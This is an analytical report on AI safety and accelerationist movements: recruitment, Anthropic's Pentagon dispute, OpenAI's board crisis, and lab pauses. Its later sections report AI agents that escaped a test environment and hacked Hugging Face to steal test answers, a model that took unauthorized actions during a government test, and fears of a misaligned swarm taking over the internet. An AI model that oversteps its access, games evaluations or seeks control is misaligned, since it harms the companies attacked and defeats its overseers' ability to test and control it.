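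Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the same thing outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto structures above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic over several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group that took no part, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

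In a sample that size, a gain of under three points is fewer than 40 people. There was also no comparison group, because almost everyone in Britain could see the news. Something else that week may therefore have caused part of the change. The experiments don't have that problem, but they recorded participants' opinions only just after they read a short text. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that disruption by one group can slightly help another.

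Moderate AI groups may not benefit as much as Friends of the Earth, which was already famous, because most people have never heard of PauseAI. The contrast also helps only if people can tell the groups apart. The experiments made the difference plain, but someone who half remembers a headline could easily confuse PauseAI with Stop AI. Public condemnation and expulsions are right, and they also help a moderate group by making the difference clearer.

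None of this extends to attempts to kill people. Just Stop Oil blocked roads and didn't attack drivers, and reading a paragraph about an unfamiliar group's tactics is very different from seeing a real family's home on fire. Research on more serious violence is less encouraging. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared mass nonviolent campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006 and found that an armed group fighting for the same cause didn't generally help them and tended to reduce participation. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated that violent protests in the United States in the 1960s moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, while nonviolent protests helped the Democrats. Riots and wars aren't close matches for a lone attacker either, but these studies give PauseAI no reason to hope that someone else's violence would make it more popular.

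## How do these movements recruit engineers, and does hostility help or hurt them?

People who worry about AI have built a series of courses and fellowships that lead from university to jobs at frontier labs and nonprofits. Accelerationists rely more on social media, investors and start-ups. The US government's attacks on Anthropic don't seem to have made it harder for the company to hire researchers. It is much less clear that the attacks helped it hire, because Anthropic was already winning the competition for staff and its shares were becoming very valuable.

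### From a student group to a lab

Many recruits start in a university group, where an "introductory fellowship" is an unpaid reading and discussion course. Students who want to do more can ask for a free call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that also runs a podcast and a job board. 80,000 Hours (2025) says it now focuses mainly on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence.

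The next step is often a course. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups that a few people in Cambridge started in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find a way to enter the field. Its courses take about 25 to 30 hours, and it gives grants to people changing careers. A recruiter's advertisement for a job there describes a plan to grow from 3,000 participants a year to more than 10,000.

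After that, people compete for research fellowships. MATS, one of the largest, pays fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, covers their housing, meals and travel, and pairs them with mentors from organizations including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Constellation's Astra Fellowship pays $8,400 a month. Labs also run their own fellowships, such as the Anthropic Fellows program. Mentors can watch a potential colleague work for months before any hiring decision.

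The last step is a job at a lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. Some people find one through the job board. For its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about the candidates it had sent them.

| Step | People | Where they went | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowships at two sets of university groups | About 935 finished in 2025, up from about 760 in 2024 | Not reported | Centre for Effective Altruism |
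| Career advice and job board | About 300 calls planned for the first quarter of 2026 | About 181 newly identified placements through the job board | 80,000 Hours |
| Courses | More than 7,000 trained | "Hundreds" at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | BlueDot Impact |
| MATS fellowship | 631 alumni by August 2026 | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security; 10% of alumni have co-founded a safety start-up | MATS |
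| Anthropic's fellowship | First cohort | More than 40% joined Anthropic full-time | Anthropic |

These rows aren't stages of a single funnel, because many people skip steps and anyone who took a BlueDot course before MATS is counted in both.

The organizations also collected these figures themselves, and the figures don't show what the programs caused. According to Longterm Wiki, a quarter of BlueDot's graduates report landing an "impactful" role within six months, but they may define "impactful" generously. By BlueDot's own account, the share of people on its 2022 alignment course who worked on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, but people who sign up for such a course are often already planning to switch careers. MATS is so selective that many of its fellows might have found similar work without it. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, counts about 2,200 applicants and 120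 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, or about one in 18.

### The accelerationist route

Effective accelerationism has no equivalent of MATS, and nobody has counted its recruits. A typical path might begin with following Beff Jezos on Twitter, joining a late-night voice chat and adding "e/acc" to a username. The label made an engineer visible to people who could offer money and jobs. The New Atlantis reports that e/acc caught the attention of people including Garry Tan and cofounders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and that some of them added the label to their own names.

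Accelerationists appealed to engineers who were bored or ashamed of working at a big company. According to Asparouhova, accelerationists saw these engineers as "chasing lavish promotions instead of making history". The obvious alternative was to found or join a start-up.

More young engineers are starting companies, but ideology may have little to do with it. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, reports that 2025 graduates of leading American computer science programs were twice as likely as the class of 2022 to call themselves founders. It also reports that entry-level hiring at a dozen large technology companies was about 65% below its 2019 level. Some of these founders would probably have taken a job at a large technology company if they had been offered one.

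Defense companies such as Anduril and Palantir recruit engineers with a different mission, that of giving the United States and its allies better weapons and intelligence. They aren't part of e/acc, but they share its view that Silicon Valley became too squeamish, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Anduril. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. That gave engineers who disagreed with the protesters a reason to look for jobs elsewhere.

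Anduril has even used its reputation to filter applicants. In 2025 it ran recruitment advertisements with the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril", which were meant to put off people who wouldn't like the work and intrigue those who would. Social scientists have studied the idea behind this method, though the slogan itself isn't evidence that it works.

### Friends and entry prices

In the summer of 1964, hundreds of mostly white college students from the North went to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered as the project began. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the original application forms, and *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) compares 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew.

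The applicants who went and those who didn't both strongly supported the project's goals, so belief couldn't explain who went. The participants belonged to more political organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had closer ties to other participants. Belief probably mattered earlier, because people who didn't care about civil rights wouldn't have applied.

Personal ties may also draw people into AI safety. A student can read about the risks alone, but a course or fellowship provides friends making the same career change. When Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in March 2026, he wrote that many of the people he most trusted and respected had already moved there. Contacts also help applicants get selected. According to *MATS fellow selection*, references from people at AI safety organizations were the kind most strongly linked to acceptance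 into the program.

Laurence Iannaccone, an economist who studies religion, explained why a group might benefit from being hard to join. *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) tries to explain how churches that forbid alcohol or require odd clothing can thrive. The argument has four steps:

1. Much of what a church offers, such as singing, friendship and help in a crisis, comes from the other members.
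2. Half-hearted members enjoy these benefits without contributing much, which makes the church worse for everyone else.
3. A costly or embarrassing rule keeps most of these people out, because belonging isn't worth the price to them.
4. The rule also makes outside activities harder to enjoy, so the members who remain put more time into the church.

Up to a point, stigma raises the average commitment of the people who join a movement, because it deters those who are less committed. Too much can deter nearly everyone, as when a church becomes so strict that almost nobody joins. Average commitment also rises among existing members when an attack drives out the least committed.

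A strict church can choose rules that devout people hardly mind, but critics choose the burdens that members of a movement under attack face. The government's hostility to effective altruism is hardest on engineers who want a security clearance or a job in the administration, and they may be as worried about AI as anyone. The stigma therefore selects for people who don't need the government as well as for people who are committed.

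### Does a mission attract applicants?

Field experiments suggest that a social mission can help an employer recruit, although none tested a mission that powerful people were denouncing. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) created a company and advertised real jobs. When they described the work as socially oriented, applications rose by 25%, about as much as they would have expected from a 36% wage increase. The people this description attracted were also more productive. Vanessa Burbano (2016) hired workers online and found that they would accept less pay after learning about the employer's charitable work.

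Other recruiters did better by appealing to self-interest. Elizabeth Linos (2018) tested recruitment postcards for a police department in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Postcards about serving the public made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone already knew that police officers do this. But people who received a postcard about the job's challenge or career benefits were about three times as likely to apply as people who received none.

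In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues (2020) recruited community health workers with advertisements that stressed either helping the community or building a career. The career advertisements drew some less altruistic applicants, but the people hired through them were more talented and just as altruistic as those hired through the community advertisements. In the areas where they worked, child malnutrition fell by 25%. So if AI safety organizations began attracting more ambitious people, their work wouldn't necessarily suffer.

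### Two predictions

Hostility should shrink the pool of applicants if stigma puts people off, but the pool could grow if hostility also publicizes the movement. Suppose 1,000 engineers have heard of a fellowship. 800 are mildly interested, and 10% of them apply. The other 200 are committed, and half of them apply. After an attack, the rates fall to 5% for the mildly interested and 45% for the committed. The table's last row assumes that the attack also triples the number of engineers who have heard of the fellowship.

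| | Mildly interested applicants | Committed applicants | Total | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 80 | 100 | 180 | 56% |
| After, with the same audience | 40 | 90 | 130 | 69% |
| After, with three times the audience | 120 | 270 | 390 | 69% |

The share of committed applicants rises by the same amount whether the attack helps or hurts recruitment, so a recruiter who notices that this year's candidates seem more dedicated can't tell from that whether the attack helped. The recruiter needs to look at the number of applicants.

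A smaller pool of recruits also matters more to some groups than to others. PauseAI needs crowds, so losing 28% of its recruits would hurt. If MATS lost 28% of its 2,200 applicants, it would still have about 13 applicants for every place. The greater danger for a fellowship like MATS is losing the best candidates, who have the most alternatives.

We don't yet have good application numbers for testing whether hostility helps or hurts recruitment to fellowships. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort closed on September 6, 2026, about a week before the administration's campaign against effective altruism, so nobody in that round was responding to it. A jump in the next round would be hard to interpret, because graduates who can't find entry-level jobs at large companies also have more reason to apply for a paid fellowship.

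The shortage of jobs may already have affected the quality of applicants. 80,000 Hours found that its job board sent organizations more weak candidates in 2025 than in 2024, although their overall satisfaction with the board was unchanged. One would expect this if publicity or unemployment were enlarging the pool, whereas barriers to joining should reduce the number of weak candidates. But the finding came too early to reflect the government's attacks.

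It will be just as hard to tell whether hostility leads to better people getting in. In four MATS cohorts before summer 2026, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and information from the applications explained at most about a quarter of the differences in ratings. A modest gain in commitment could easily go unnoticed.

### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic is the most direct test, because the government punished it as well as insulting it. Around the start of March 2026, the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No American company had been designated one before.

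Anthropic sued over its blacklisting by the Pentagon, and a federal judge ruled in its favor in August, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. A month later, a different court upheld the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2 to 1, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

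The designation lost Anthropic business but did its engineers little harm, and in their own circles it may even have been a compliment. In *How Anthropic may benefit from its fight with Trump*, Meyersohn and Gold quote a former engineer at xAI, a rival company, who said that the dispute "made Anthropic look like heroes". Stigma puts people off only if it comes from someone whose opinion they value, or from someone their employers and families listen to.

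Two senior people, Schwarzer and Caitlin Kalinowski, left OpenAI soon after it agreed to supply the Pentagon. Kalinowski had led its robotics and hardware work for 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). She objected to the contract and called the decision a matter of "principle, not people". She and Schwarzer both appear in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. Only Schwarzer was reported to be joining Anthropic, and he praised its people and values in his post without mentioning the Pentagon.

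More people sympathized with Anthropic than joined it. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's lawsuit, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Dean left Google that August to start a new company.

Anthropic's most impressive staffing figures predate the dispute. Fortune (2025) cites SignalFire's finding that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's head of recruiting had said that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted. Meyersohn and Gold mention the retention and acceptance figures in their article about how the dispute might help recruitment, but neither figure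 can show the dispute's effect.

Two estimates of Anthropic's hiring could also be misread as showing a surge after the designation. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports SignalFire's mid-2025 estimate that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives a figure of 22 to 1 from Zeki Data, a British company. But Zeki's figure is also for 2025, before the designation, and it covers a narrower group of research and advanced engineering staff.

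According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, moved there in June. But current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including low morale, rivals' pay and the lab's turn from open-ended research toward products.

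The government's hostility didn't visibly stop Anthropic from hiring elite researchers, and there is only anecdotal evidence that it attracted them. Zeki publishes quarterly ratios for DeepMind. The same ratios for Anthropic, from before and after March 2026, would be a much better test, especially if compared with OpenAI's.

Law firms are a parallel case. In 2025 Trump issued orders restricting several firms' work with the government. Some firms made deals, while four sued. Lindsey Higgins, who directs legal recruitment at WilmerHale, one of the four, said the firm got "a surge of candidates" from firms that had made deals. Lawyers could compare similar employers that had responded to the same threat in opposite ways, as engineers could with Anthropic and OpenAI. But a recruiter has an incentive to describe a surge, and Higgins gave no numbers.

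Hiring people for a mission also gives them a reason to quit if the company seems to depart from it. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, partly because the company had changed a long-standing safety policy. Disappointing its staff may be a greater risk to such an employer than a defense secretary's anger.

### Recruits who refuse the label

The entry requirements Iannaccone describes work only if people must meet them to get the benefits. A strict church can turn away someone who wants the friendship but won't follow the dress code. But an engineer can take a BlueDot course, win a MATS fellowship and join Anthropic without claiming to be an effective altruist. Anthropic's leaders avoid the label, and Olvera thinks many newcomers to AI safety have no interest in the wider movement.

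The stigma attached to effective altruism therefore filters who uses the name but probably does little to filter who works on AI safety. Programs can select for belief more directly. MATS, for example, scores applicants partly on their account of how their work would reduce the risks, which is a cheap and effective screen according to the analysis of its selection process.

This also makes it hard to measure whether hostility deters recruits. If fewer engineers called themselves effective altruists next year while more applied for safety fellowships, the movement would have fewer members but no fewer people doing its work.

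### Pay and prestige

Ideology and self-interest both give people reasons to join Anthropic. Someone who joins to make AI safer also gets a high salary, interesting colleagues, a well-known employer on their résumé and shares in a company that is preparing to go public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said Dario Amodei was worried about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. Researchers also told Axios that they wanted computing power and influence over what gets built. Some feared that AI would soon do more of their work, which gave them a reason to earn as much as possible now.

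The strongest evidence that a mission helps keep engineers comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta tried to hire its rivals' staff, with some packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei refused to raise pay in response and said that Anthropic lost only two people to Meta, while OpenAI, which paid bonuses, lost "several dozen". But Amodei was speaking at a Morgan Stanley conference and wanted Anthropic to look good. Staff who stayed also kept their shares in a company then valued at $170 billion, so turning Meta down wasn't necessarily a financial sacrifice.

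Prestige matters earlier in the process too. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a 2025 survey in which alumni said how the fellowship had helped them. They mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Still, people expect these benefits from any elite program, whatever it teaches. A movement that offers a good career can attract people who would never have joined for its beliefs, and they may be the first to leave if the career stops being good.

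### Do recruits speed up what they fear?

Some effective altruists and rationalists think sending talented people to frontier labs is a mistake. A lab needs good engineers to build more powerful models, and hiring people who care about safety makes it look responsible. Even safety research can make AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI risk, showed how to train a system on people's judgments about which of two results was better. OpenAI later used the method to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race.

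In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should take OpenAI's vacancies off its job board because the company had shown it couldn't be trusted. 80,000 Hours kept listing roles there that focused on safety and security. Its defenders can reply that OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, and that a worried person in the job is better than an indifferent one.

That reply is stronger for some jobs than for others. Hiring one of a hundred equally good engineers hardly changes how fast a lab moves, but hiring one of the few people in the world who can do the work may speed the lab up a lot. The best graduates of the safety fellowships are more likely to be among those few, so the programs' success makes the objection more serious. MATS's 75% figure doesn't rebut the objection either, because someone who works in AI safety at a lab may still be helping to build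 a more capable product.

Hostility from within the safety community could affect who takes jobs at a lab. If protesters treat everyone who works there as complicit, people who share the protesters' fears are the most likely to stay away. The lab might then move more slowly because it lacks talent, or it might hire people who don't worry about the risks.

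## How much sway do these movements have inside AI labs?

Effective altruists and rationalists helped create one frontier lab, Anthropic, and people who share their fears hold senior jobs at several others. They have had less influence over the labs' month-to-month decisions. Three of the four pauses or delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed safety incidents involving the labs' own models, and a lab with no ties to any movement might well have paused too. Accelerationists have had even less visible effect inside the labs, because competition already pushes the companies to build quickly.

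### A test for sway

Members of a movement can found a lab, or join its board and fire the chief executive. They can work on its safety team, which decides what dangers to test for. Funders and investors can attach conditions to their money. Employees can sign petitions or resign, and those who resign deprive the company of their skills and draw attention to their reasons.

None of this counts as sway unless the lab would probably have decided differently without the movement. Suppose that after its model hacks another company, a lab with nobody from the movement would pause training 70% of the time, and a lab with many people from it would pause 90% of the time. Out of every 90 pauses at the second lab, 70 would have happened anyway, so if that lab pauses, there is only about a 22% chance that the movement made the difference.

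People can also share a movement's belief without getting it from the movement. An engineer who has just watched a model break out of its test environment might be alarmed even if they have never read an essay on LessWrong.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner; and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, McCauley as a board member of Effective Ventures' British arm and Toner as a former employee of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI had come with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy. He left the board in 2021, the year Toner joined.

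Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman was back within a week, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

The directors gave other reasons under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided concerns about Altman, and that the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Newsday reports. Sutskever had been thinking about those concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, complained that he told people opposite things, according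 to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Witnesses also said Altman resisted the board's oversight, but he denied trying to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. Those claims were about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

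A director could have all these complaints without thinking that AI might kill anyone. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that a loss of trust caused it, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Effective altruism's ideas therefore probably didn't decide the vote.

Effective altruism's network may have made Sam Altman's 2023 firing from OpenAI possible. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. If two people loyal to Altman had held their seats, the vote would have failed four to two. The movement's ideas may also have affected how long the directors held out. Few directors of an ordinary company would accept its destruction, but when executives warned that the firing could destroy OpenAI, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission.

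The staff letter isn't good evidence of accelerationist feeling either. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Many also liked Altman or didn't want to be the only one who hadn't signed. The directors had the legal power to fire him but couldn't run a company whose staff and main investor were ready to leave.

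### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Much of the company's early money came from people close to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder who funds research on existential risk, led the first round, worth $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, worth $580 million, in 2022. His businesses supplied about $500 million of that, roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then. Dario Amodei has since said that Bankman-Fried's shares gave him no voting rights.

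In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would eventually choose most of its directors. The first five trustees included Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher well known among rationalists. But the directors the trust later chose include Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, so it doesn't appear to be trying to fill the board with effective altruists.

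Anthropic's leaders deny that effective altruism defines the company, and Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member. The Trump adviser who wrote the September memo called the connections "The Anthropic knot", and Curi and Caputo note that one of them is Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic himself. The denials can be honest and still leave the question of influence open, because people can reject an identity and still get money, colleagues and ideas from those who accept it.

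Anthropic's founding is the clearest case of a movement passing the test. The founders had led some of OpenAI's most important research, so they could probably have raised money elsewhere, though perhaps less, later, and from investors who cared less about safety. Since then, Amazon and Google have invested far more than the early backers did, and the company has sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's later decisions don't always suggest that effective altruists control the company. It had pledged to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic replaced this pledge with more flexible rules. A board member argued against "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition apparently mattered more in this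 case than a rule that many people who worried about AI had wanted.

Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic's caution also changes its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the movement could influence labs where it has few members, because they compete for the same engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger close to the rationalists, likes the idea but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that applicants may praise a practice to get hired, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

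### The July 2026 statement

On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development in case that became necessary.

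Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from that evening. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 2% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to effective altruism, had the largest share of signers, as one would expect if the movement had some sway there. But about nine in ten of its staff hadn't signed. The organizers seem to have focused on senior people, so many of the others may never have considered signing.

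The signers also disagreed about a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A pseudonymous colleague assured accelerationist followers that the statement wasn't a call to stop. O'Callahan (2026) writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he signed simply because he agrees with the statement. He thinks critics look for hidden motives partly because they would find it disturbing if so many insiders were sincerely worried.

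The statement was a joint request to the government from employees and executives, so it is hard to describe as staff putting pressure on management. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

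There are also good explanations that don't involve a movement. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026) recounts in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the government had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay a third. Companies that face unpredictable restrictions have a reason to ask for predictable ones. Each lab would also rather slow down alongside its rivals than alone. The signers could still be sincere, since people can want a rule both because it is right and because it protects their employer.

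Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, before the break-in came to light. Quartz (2026) reports that the company supported a pause that several labs could verify, but not one it would carry out alone. So the break-in can't explain all of the support for a pause, though it probably explains why so many people at other labs signed.

The pause movement got much less than it wanted. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's research institute, thought the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and its engineers wouldn't begin by praising better commutes. Mowshowitz thinks the mild wording made so many signatures possible. The open letter of 2023 had already raised the idea that governments might need to slow AI down. By 2026 that idea had reached people running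 the labs, but in a form that required no immediate action from them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reports that he accused both companies of developing AI irresponsibly. He also urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

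Coxon was harder for the companies to dismiss than an activist would have been. He had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so nobody could easily call him an outsider who didn't understand the technology. He had also left two months before he would have received his equity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). His post had more than 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by late September, according to Johnston.

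Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress called for some kind of action. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes these reactions and argues that the loudest warnings about AI come from the rationalist subculture, whose alumni staff the labs and safety institutes. For example, the nearly 500 people at a rationalist winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 included employees of organizations that build AI or try to contain it. Their attendance is evidence of friendships and shared ideas, but it doesn't show that these changed any particular decision.

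An earlier resignation got less attention. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, wrote a letter that quoted poets and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). Coxon claimed more simply that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he posted this after a summer in which AI agents had hacked real companies. Without those incidents, his post might have had far fewer readers.

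Its effect on the labs is uncertain. Amodei published an essay on slowing AI within a week, but Coxon probably didn't cause it, because Anthropic had already promised at the start of September to say more about the subject "in the coming weeks". He may have hurried the essay along or brought it more readers. It is unclear how many colleagues followed his advice to rethink their work.

### The essays and the pauses

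In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and proposed that first democratic countries and then the whole world coordinate on the pace of development.

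Amodei still disagrees with the pause movement about 2023, writing that a pause "made little sense" then because researchers couldn't have learned much from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. As late as November, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The labs had by then paused or delayed some of their work four times.

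| Lab | What it paused or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training, for two weeks | Its models hacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, one in which its model took unauthorized actions during a British government test |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1, 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
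| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Incidents are the obvious explanation for the first three. A carmaker might stop a production line after an accident even if none of its employees belonged to a safety movement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that a well-known OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon suggested the July statement deserved credit for the summer pauses. But the day after the statement came out, Mowshowitz mentioned a podcast in which Altman had already said that OpenAI had at least partly halted its work. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, months before the statement.

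The movement had more influence on what happened after the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic asked METR to investigate, and OpenAI also brought in Redwood Research. METR began as a project at Christiano's research center, and Redwood got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy. Without such groups, the labs would still have fixed the security holes, but they might not have found outsiders with the skills to examine why the models had misbehaved. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators also depends on such people being available.

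Anthropic's delay in November is a better candidate for a decision these movements swayed, because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A commenter added that Anthropic was moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. A company with other founders might not have accepted the delay. But the weights were Anthropic's most valuable property, so it also had commercial reasons to protect them. Customers and new shareholders might also value a reputation for caution, and lawmakers were considering rules that Anthropic wanted to influence.

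Even if the movement caused the delay, it may not have gained much time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is probably because research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods once it starts. Lifland and his colleagues think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They want an immediate pause and an international agreement, so they have some reason to see smaller steps as inadequate, but they don't dismiss everything Anthropic did.

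They were more impressed by Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. They estimate that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for a law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This approach gains more time because it slows the use of AI to build better AI, which is what Amodei says worries him.

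### Accelerationists in the labs

Accelerationists can reach the labs through investors, executives and lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz has owned shares in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future. Yet it is hard to name a lab decision that would have been different without effective accelerationism. Companies already want to release products before their rivals. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training, the executive who defended the change mentioned competitors, not accelerationist ideas.

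These movements may have more influence through lobbying, which can remove an obligation before a lab has to decide whether to accept it. Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed. But OpenAI, Meta and several prominent Democrats opposed it too, so he might have vetoed it without the firm's opposition. Johnston thinks the September 2026 attacks on AI safety won support among politicians, but that doesn't mean they changed what researchers at the labs do.

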